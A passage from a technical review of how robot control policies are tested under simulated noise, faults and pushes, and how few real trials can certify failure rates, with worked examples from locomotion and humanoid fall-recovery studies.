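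| Expert recordings | 10,814 | 6% |
| Mixed expert and mediocre recordings | 9,756 | 19% |
| Practice in the simulator | 7,187 | 58% |
| Mediocre recordings | 5,536 | 59% |

The slower groups kept a larger share of their return. A slower gait may leave more room for motor errors. An experimenter could check this by training policies on recordings with different amounts of variety and comparing them at the same speed. Even if slowness protects the robot, it was not a precaution here, because the policies had no information about the faults.

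Ayabe and colleagues then tried to make the policies more robust by adding faults to the expert recordings. Random faults made little difference for the Hopper and Ant and lowered HalfCheetah's returns. Worst-case faults did much more harm. Even with no fault in the test, HalfCheetah's average return fell from 10,814 to 857.

Much of this failure comes from how they made the data. They changed the recorded commands but kept the recorded movements and rewards, as if the robot had moved the same way under different commands. A policy that imitates such data learns to issue the faulty commands itself, so running it is much like running a normal policy with a permanent fault. This would also explain why HalfCheetah scored higher when the test added random faults (1,805) than when it added none (857), since a random fault can partly cancel the learned one.

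Ayabe and colleagues acknowledge that the data lacked the outcomes of the changed commands. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against training with noise. A fair test would be to run the robot with a faulty motor and record what happens.

Anyone repeating the study would also need to correct a likely misprint in the pseudocode, which uses the faulty command to compute the reward but the original command to compute the robot's next state. If the program had followed the pseudocode, the fault would never have affected the motion. The Hopper's reward barely depends on the commands themselves but still fell by a large amount, so the actual program must have applied the fault to the motion too.

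### Speeding and entering forbidden areas

Lee and colleagues (2025) used Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark in which robots must respect safety limits. They added their command noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05, because the tasks were otherwise deterministic. In one group of tasks, robots such as the Hopper had to run without going too fast. In the other, a simple robot called Point had to move around while following rules such as avoiding obstacles. The benchmark counts each time step in which a robot breaks a limit, but a violation does not end the run or change the robot's motion.

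The policy maximises average return while keeping a conditional value at risk (CVaR) below a limit. This CVaR is calculated over the worst fraction of time steps, not of runs, so a robot that speeds briefly in every run can get the same value as one that speeds for a long time in a few runs.

For speed, such a limit creates a safety margin that depends on the noise. Suppose the limit is 2 metres per second, the CVaR covers the fastest 10% of steps, and the robot's speed is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second. The fastest tenth of steps then averages about 0.18 metres per second above the mean, so the robot has to aim for a mean of about 1.82. A limit on average speed would let it aim for 2.

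In 100 runs after training, the speeds matched the CVaR threshold that the algorithm had learned. Lee and colleagues also saw the robot move more cautiously than one trained with ordinary PPO. But the speed limit would slow a robot even without noise. To find out how much of the caution is a response to noise, an experimenter would have to train the policy with and without noise and compare the mean speeds.

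The navigation results look very strong:

| Task | Cost per run, PPO and risk-averse | Reward per run, PPO and risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 and 0 | 24.29 and 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 and 0 | 60.18 and 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 and 0 | 21.89 and 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 and 0 | 0.93 and 2.42 |

Each number is an average over only ten runs. If none of the ten had a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. In Button, the risk-averse policy lost almost 90% of the reward, so some of its safety may come from doing little of the task. In Push, it earned more than the unconstrained policy. The unconstrained policy could have behaved the same way, so PPO must have failed to find the best policy there.

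A more basic problem is that PPO had no safety limit at all. The comparison shows that a limit reduces violations but not that a risk-averse limit is better than an ordinary one. In the navigation tasks, the two are mathematically equivalent. A time step either breaks a rule (1) or does not (0). If a share p of steps breaks a rule, the CVaR over the worst fraction β is

p / β, for p up to β

Keeping this below a limit c is the same as keeping the average violation rate p below β × c. With β = 10% and c = 0.05, for example, the robot may break a rule in at most 0.5% of steps. A risk-neutral policy limited to that average rate would be under the same constraint.

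Lee and colleagues add that, compared with the benchmark's published results for other PPO-based methods, only their method reached exactly zero violations. The published results come from separate experiments by the benchmark's creators, so the noise and the length of training may differ. A direct test would need to train a policy with an ordinary average limit in the same noise and on the speed tasks, where the two kinds of limit actually differ.

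### Broad suites and robot arms

Robust Gymnasium, released in 2025, offers more than sixty tasks and can disturb a robot's observations, commands, rewards and surroundings. This range makes it harder for experimenters to pick only tasks that suit one method. But to study risk avoidance, they still have to find or create tasks with a safer alternative.

A robot arm can drop an object, recover, and still complete its task, so a test should count drops as well as successes. The same applies to tests of vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. The names of disturbances also need checking against what they change. In Colosseum V2, a benchmark for robot manipulation, "action perturbations" change the properties of objects and the starting conditions, so a lower success rate under them does not show how well a model copes with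 errors in its own movements.

An experimenter could test whether a vision-language-action model avoids risk by adding noise to the gripper command in a task that can be done by either lifting or sliding an object. The instruction could mention the weak grip in half the runs. If the model slides the object more often when warned, it is responding to the danger and not just showing a general tendency to slide.

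### Which hazards the robots could avoid

The tests cover some hazards much better than others:

| Hazard | Tests with a safer alternative | Tests mainly of success under disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | A cube choosing between three bridges | Hopper and Walker2D in the wind, legged robots with faulty motors |
| Excessive speed | HalfCheetah with noise or random penalties above a speed limit, robots with speed limits in Safety-Gymnasium | None of those described here |
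| Dropping an object | An arm that can lift or slide a box | Arms scored only by success rate |
| Entering a forbidden area | Solo8 leaning near a fragile object, ContinuousLaserTag, navigation in Safety-Gymnasium | None of those described here |

The largest gap is in tests of falling, because no robot in these benchmarks had to both keep its balance and choose its route. The cube on the bridges could choose its route but had no legs, and the legged robots could not leave the wind. Letting a legged robot choose between a short, windy path and a longer, calm one would test both.

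## How far simulated noise stands in for real hazard

A planner that falls in one of 1,000 noisy simulated runs may fall far more often on a real floor. To conclude from the simulation that the robot is safe, an engineer has to accept four premises:

1. The injected noise resembles the disturbances the robot will meet, in size, duration and frequency.
2. The simulated robot responds to them as the real one would.
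3. The failures that the test counts include all the real ones that matter.
4. The cost of each failure in the score reflects the harm it would do.

The early tests with the bridges and the slipping box can't support any of these claims, because they used no physical robot. The evidence has to come from tests that moved from noisy simulation to hardware, and from tests in which people pushed real robots.

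### Walking policies trained with random forces

The best case for simulated noise comes from training. In *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization* (2024), Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues trained walking policies for two four-legged robots, ANYmal C and Unitree A1, in simulation while random torques disturbed their joints. The policies then worked on the real robots. The method adapts random force injection, which Valassakis and colleagues tried on robot arms in 2020. The usual alternative, domain randomisation, requires someone to choose which physical parameters to vary and a sensible range for each.

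During training, the torque on each joint was

Kp × (target angle − angle) − Kd × joint speed + random torque

The first two terms pull the joint towards the angle that the policy has chosen. The researchers compared four versions of the random term:

| Version | Random torque |
|---|---|
| RFI | A new value at every update of the joint controller |
| RAO | A constant offset for the whole run |
| ERFI-C | The sum of both |
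| ERFI-50 | RFI in half of the parallel simulations, RAO in the other half |

The researchers had also tried applying random forces and torques to the robot's body. When these exceeded 5 N or 3 N m, ANYmal learned to pronk, jumping off all four legs at once. This gait resisted pushes well, but it wasted energy and was unsuitable for the real robot, so they applied noise only to the joints.

Campanaro and colleagues compared the policies in a different simulator from the one used for training. ANYmal had eight seconds to climb a random staircase, and failed if it fell or moved forward less than 2.5 metres. The researchers changed one condition at a time, such as body mass, which was 27 kg in training and ranged from 22 to 65 kg in the test.

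Across these masses, ERFI-50 and RAO had success rates on average 53% higher than RFI's, and ERFI-C's was 41% higher. These are probably percentage points, because the paper also puts ERFI-C 12% below the other two. ERFI-50 and RAO came close to a policy trained with randomised physical parameters and a learned model of the motors, and sometimes beat it. ERFI-50 did this with only two settings to tune, the limits of the two random torques. When the robot carried an arm it had never trained with, the advantage over RFI grew to about 62%.

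The success criterion was lenient. In the earlier preprint, Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2022) report an average speed error of about 0.265 metres per second at a commanded speed of 0.5.

The researchers ran ERFI-50, the best performer in simulation, on real robots. ANYmal walked over uneven ground outdoors and carried the arm, and the A1 recovered from slips on wet ground and withstood kicks. This is good evidence that random torques can prepare a robot for conditions nobody has measured. But the evidence consists of pictures and videos, with no count of falls.

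RFI, which most resembles the noise injected in many tests, did worst. A constant offset alone did about as well as the mixture. The offset acts like an extra load or a badly calibrated joint, so the policies apparently learned more from steady errors than from rapidly changing ones. Glossop and colleagues found a similar pattern in their cart-pole experiments, where varying the masses helped and white noise did not. However, the mass test favours the constant offset because an added mass is itself a steady error.

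### Why a good training method can give wrong failure rates

Noise used to train a policy only has to cover a broad enough range of disturbances. No real joint receives a new random torque at every update, but a policy that can cope with this may also cope with a sticky gear. If the noise is used to measure a failure rate, however, it has to produce each disturbance about as often as it occurs in the real world.

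Suppose that a robot falls whenever a push exceeds 80 N. Its failure rate depends entirely on how the experimenter draws the pushes:

| Distribution of pushes | Share that causes a fall |
|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 100 N | 20% |
| Exponential with a mean of 40 N | 14% |
| Exponential with a mean of 20 N | 1.8% |

A policy trained with the uniform pushes could work well in all three cases, although its failure rate in training would be 11 times the real rate in the third. Comparisons between robots are more reliable than the failure rate itself, because a robot that withstands pushes of up to 90 N would fall less often under any of these distributions than one with a lower limit.

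The failure rate still matters for a planner that chooses between routes. In the earlier two-route example, a planner that maximises CVaR over the worst 10% of runs switches to the detour once the short route fails in 2% of runs. It should take the detour if real pushes average 40 N, but not if they average 20 N, so a simulation with the wrong distribution of pushes could reward the wrong choice.

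A policy can adapt to the noise it trains with, so testing it with the same noise probably overstates how well it would handle unfamiliar disturbances.

### Errors that do not average out

Even if the simulated pushes match real ones, the simulated robot may respond to them differently than a real robot would. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) lists inaccurate contact physics and friction coefficients, and differences in lighting and texture, among the causes of the sim-to-real gap. Unlike noise, these errors tend to shift the result in the same direction in every run.

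A simulated robot that passes 3 centimetres from a ledge, while noise shifts it sideways with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, falls in about one run in 740. If a badly mounted camera on the real robot also brings it 2 centimetres closer to the edge every time, it falls in about one run in six. More simulated runs would not reveal this higher rate, because the simulation leaves out the camera error.

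Stronger noise is a poor substitute for the missing error. Raising the standard deviation to 3 centimetres would also produce a fall in one run in six on one path, but it would exaggerate the danger on the other. On the path 9 centimetres from the edge, the simulation would predict one fall in 740 runs, while the real robot would still be 7 standard deviations from falling.

A small error in the friction coefficient can determine whether a robot slips. With a coefficient of 0.5, a robot can brake at up to 4.9 m/s² before its feet slip, but with 0.3 the limit is 2.9 m/s², so a robot that brakes at 4 m/s² slips only on the more slippery floor. Delays matter because a tipping robot speeds up as it falls. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the ground and it tips like a uniform rigid pole, an extra delay of 50 milliseconds lets a small tilt grow by a further 15% before the correction starts.

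Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, provide a striking example with the Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.3 metres tall. They compared their own controller for falling and getting up, FIRM, with an earlier one called HoST. The simulated tests varied the robot's starting posture and mass and added noise to its observations. These are the shares of attempts in which the robot got up:

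| Controller | Simulation, flat | Simulation, uneven | Real flat mat | Real slippery surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoST | 99.4% | 23.2% | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| FIRM | 96.3% | 93.2% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

HoST did slightly better on simulated flat ground and far worse on the real mat. Ten trials are few, but a controller with a true success rate of 99.4% would almost never fail nine of them. Xu and colleagues observed that the robot's legs often crossed under HoST. They had adapted HoST themselves from its published code, which may have caused some of its trouble. The simulated test on flat ground did not reveal the problem, whatever its cause.

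HoST fell far behind FIRM in the simulated test on uneven ground, so an engineer who looked at several kinds of simulated terrain would have predicted the real ranking correctly. This is a reason to vary the simulated surroundings widely, even if no single version matches the real floor.

### Pushing real humanoids

A direct check of a simulated push would apply the same push to the real robot, but protecting the robot can make this impossible. In *Standing Tall*, Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai (2025) tested a program that predicts falls by Digit, a two-legged robot 1.6 metres tall, while it is standing. The program's neural networks had trained on simulated pushes to the centre of the back. The real Digit's computer is there, so the researchers used a pole to push another part of the back. They also attached a slack safety cable and cut the motor power when they detected a fall.

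In simulation, the standing controller could withstand sudden pushes of up to 207.4 N and gradual ones of up to 28.8 N. The hardware trials did not measure the forces, so they could not confirm either limit.

The fall-prediction program had made no false alarms for pushes to the centre of the back. In further simulations, Prabhakaran and colleagues pushed the robot at 16 places, and the false-alarm rate was 2% to 4% on the front and back of the torso and 13% on the sides. Further training with side pushes almost eliminated the false alarms, but the program then took about 0.16 seconds longer to predict a fall. A test with pushes to only one place would have missed the problem, however many random strengths it used.

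Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude, based partly on earlier tests with recorded data, that simulation can effectively predict hardware outcomes. Their new hardware trials add little support. The program ran almost as fast as in simulation, and it predicted falls an average of 1.04 seconds ahead, compared with 1.14 seconds in simulation. But a recovery controller took over whenever the program predicted a fall, so nobody knows which predictions were right. There were also few trials, and the paper gives the total as 13 but lists eight sudden pushes and six gradual ones, which makes 14.

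Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoco*, were less gentle with Tiangong 3.0, a 64.5 kg humanoid that can get up by itself after a fall. They kicked it while it stood, walked and ran, and recorded every attempt:

| Outcome | While standing | While walking | While running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed up | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Fell and recovered | 34 | 1 | 3 |
| Hardware protection | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| All kicks | 47 | 10 | 11 |

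"Hardware protection" means that a safety mechanism triggered at once, so the policy could not continue. This happened in nine attempts, and the policy recovered or kept going in the other 59. An engineer interested in the policy could exclude the nine interruptions and report a success rate of 100%, but a user who needs the robot to carry on would count them as failures, which gives 87%.

The simulated test produced no such interruptions. In simulation, Fu and colleagues pushed the moving robot's torso with 1,600 to 2,000 N for 0.3 seconds, and the robot got up and resumed its task in 97% of trials. Such a push would accelerate a free body of the robot's mass to between 7 and 9 metres per second, so the pushes were hardly too gentle. The simulation did not model the protection mechanism behind the interruptions, so stronger noise would not have produced them.

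The two success rates cannot be used to validate each other, because the researchers did not measure or control the strength of the kicks. They acknowledge that the trials do not show the largest force the robot can recover from. The robot also walked and ran outdoors for about ten minutes without falling, but at the usual 95% confidence limit, that is compatible with as many as 18 falls an hour.

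### Broken parts, bystanders and the cost of a fall

A real fall may bend a robot's joint or crack its housing, which makes the next fall more likely. When a simulation restores the robot before every run, the test measures only how often an undamaged robot fails.

Falls also differ in severity. Xu and colleagues compared FIRM with a robot that went limp when it lost its balance. The limp robot had the highest accelerations and joint forces, and the forces on its base exceeded 400 N. FIRM reduced the impacts by changing how the robot landed. A test that only counts falls would miss this improvement because the robot falls either way.

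These measurements concern damage to the robot, but harm to people depends on what the robot hits. A 64.5 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres releases about 440 joules, whether it lands on a mat or on a child. Likewise, a dropped sponge and a dropped kettle of boiling water each count as one drop. To represent these differences, the experimenter has to put people and fragile objects in the simulated room and give each kind of collision its own penalty.

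People don't behave like independent noise either. They bump into robots, and some may try to catch one that is falling. Suppose that a robot falls on 1% of its trips and somebody is close enough to be hit 10% of the time. If the two are unrelated, a fall endangers somebody on 0.1% of trips. But if half of the falls happen because a person nearby has bumped into the robot, the figure is

0.5% + 0.5% × 10% = 0.55%

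The danger is 5.5 times as high, although the robot falls no more often. A planner could reduce the danger by choosing an empty corridor, but a test with random pushes and no people does not reward that choice.

### A steel ball on a pendulum

Standard tests could make physical pushes repeatable. The standards organisation ASTM is developing one for legged robots, under work item WK86916. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, describe a trial of it with a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. A 500-gram steel ball, 50 millimetres across, swings from a fixed height into the robot's body while the robot stands still, with its feet in the same starting places each time. After the robot has steadied itself, the experimenters measure how far it has moved and turned.

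The fixed height makes the strength of the blow easy to calculate. If the ball drops by 1 metre, for example, it hits the robot at 4.4 m/s. It would change the speed of a free 15 kg robot by 0.14 m/s if it stayed in contact, and by 0.29 m/s if it bounced off without losing energy. An experimenter can apply the same blow in simulation and compare how the simulated and real robots move, which tests the second premise directly.

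The real robot's response also varies from one blow to the next. Chen and Weng note that its posture differs slightly from trial to trial, so the ball does not always hit the same area. A simulation in which the robot always stands exactly the same way would miss this variation.

The test does not count falls, and a single light blow from the ball is unlike a person leaning on the robot. The Go2 also has no choice of route, so the test measures recovery rather than avoidance. To study avoidance, an experimenter could swing the ball across the shorter of two paths and record which path the robot takes.

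### Paired trials

A few real trials can also correct the average of many simulated ones. Badithela and colleagues call their method SureSim. They draw a set of test conditions at random, for example different objects in different positions, and recreate each one in the simulator. The robot attempts all of them in simulation and a random few in reality. In its simplest form, the estimate of the real success rate is

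average of the additional simulated results + average of (real result − simulated result) over the paired trials

where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Suppose that a robot succeeds in 90% of 1,000 additional simulated trials. In 40 paired trials, it succeeds 36 times in simulation and 30 times in reality. The average difference is −6/40, or −15 percentage points, so the estimate is 90% − 15% = 75%.

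The real trials alone would also have given 30/40 = 75%. The benefit of the simulation is a smaller margin of error, and this depends on whether the two robots fail in the same trials:

| In the 40 paired trials | Simulator fails in the same trials | Simulator fails in unrelated trials |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 30 | 27 |
| Only the simulated robot succeeds | 6 | 9 |
| Only the real robot succeeds | 0 | 3 |
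| Both fail | 4 | 1 |
| Standard error of the estimate | 5.7 points | 8.4 points |

With real trials alone, the standard error would be 6.8 points. Adding the first simulator makes the estimate from 40 real trials about as precise as one from 57. The second simulator has the same average error, but using it gives a worse estimate than using the real trials alone. A steady bias in a simulator is therefore easier to correct than an unpredictable one.

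Badithela and colleagues calculate a confidence interval that is valid for small samples and for any score between 0 and 1. In tests with robot arms, their method needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials. They describe one case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help. One variant limits the loss from a poor simulator by reserving a quarter of the permitted error for an interval based on real trials alone.

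Pairing is difficult when the disturbance is random, because the experimenter has to measure what happened to the real robot and replay it in the simulator. This is possible with the steel ball, but not with a kick of unknown strength. A planner that searches at random may also choose different actions in the two versions of a trial, which weakens the match.

### Betting on the real results

The method of Chen and Weng, published in August 2026, doesn't need pairs. It tests every possible value of the true failure rate with imaginary bets, and keeps the values that it cannot rule out. For a candidate rate μ, the bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Each real trial multiplies the wealth by

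1 + λ × (y − μ)

where y is 1 if the robot fails and 0 if it does not. The stake λ is negative when the bettor expects fewer failures than μ, and positive when the bettor expects more. If μ is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. When it does reach 20, the method rules out μ at the 95% confidence level.

The simulators only determine the stakes. Before the real trials, each one supplies its mean result m and variance v. The method averages these over all the simulators, gives more weight to those that have matched the real results so far, and sets the stake to

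λ = κ × (m − μ) / (v + (m − μ)²)

within limits that keep the wealth positive. The constant κ, at most 1, sets how boldly to bet.

Suppose the candidate rate is 20%, κ = 1, and the real robot never fails. A simulator that predicts 5% failures leads to the largest stake allowed, just short of −1.25. Each trial then multiplies the wealth by almost 1.25, and after 14 trials the wealth has passed 20, so the method rules out the candidate rate. A simulator that predicts 50% failures leads to a stake of 0.88, and each trial multiplies the wealth by 0.82. With that simulator alone, the method could not rule out 20%.

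A poor simulator widens the interval but does not invalidate it, because the bets are fair at the true rate whatever the stakes. The experimenter can also check the interval after every trial and stop at any time, which would invalidate many ordinary confidence intervals.

Chen and Weng report that their intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those of nine other methods, in tests with synthetic data and three real robots. The gain fell to 32% with up to 30 trials and 10% with up to ten. The average leaves out SureSim, which they could apply to only one of the tasks, and the t-test and z-test, which they excluded for lacking a guarantee. The t-test sometimes gave narrower intervals than their method.

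The size of the gain also depends on the methods in the comparison. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the methods the paper reviews, gives a margin of 25 percentage points after 30 trials regardless of the results, so it is easy to improve on.

The researchers had no simulation of the Go2 for the steel-ball test, so they gave the method a collection of invented statistical distributions instead. It still produced narrower intervals than the other methods with a guarantee. This helps people who lack a good simulator, but it also means that a narrow interval is not evidence that a simulator is accurate.

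### What these methods can certify

SureSim and the betting method can both certify an average, such as a failure rate, for one controller under stated conditions. Both use real results instead of assuming that the simulator is accurate. The real trials must still fairly sample the conditions in which the robot will work. If the experimenters never push the robot near its computer, the certificate does not cover such pushes. The score must also count all the relevant failures. A test of Tiangong that left out the protection events would certify too high a success rate.

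Neither method can certify that failures are very rare after only a few real trials. In the betting method, a trial without a failure can multiply the wealth by at most 1/(1 − μ), so after n such trials it can rule out μ only if

(1 − μ)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

After 30 real trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5%, the same as direct counting would give without a simulator. Even a perfect simulator cannot lower this limit, and the same is true for SureSim. Suppose the real robot fails in 9% of trials for a reason the simulator omits. There is a 5.9% chance that 30 real trials contain no failure, so a method that then reported a limit below 9% would be wrong too often for a 95% guarantee. Certifying a failure rate below one in 1,000 would still take about 3,000 real trials without a failure.

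An engineer can get a tighter upper limit on the real failure rate by assuming that the simulator is nearly right. Chen and Weng describe a 2024 method by Vincent and colleagues that does this. If the simulated failure rate is 0.1% and the real rate is assumed to be at most 1 percentage point higher, the limit is 1.1%. The guarantee depends on that assumption, and confirming the assumption with real trials alone would take roughly 300 trials without a failure.

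Route choice is easier to test on hardware than falls are, because the experimenter can stop each trial once the robot has committed to a route, before it falls. If a planner takes the safe route in all 30 trials, the 95% upper limit on its use of the dangerous route is 9.5%. If separate trials with a safety cable give a 95% upper limit of 40% on how often the robot falls on the dangerous route, then falls on that route occur in at most 3.8% of all trips. The confidence in this combined limit is at least 90%, because each of the two limits has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. The 3.8% excludes falls on the safe route, which need separate trials.
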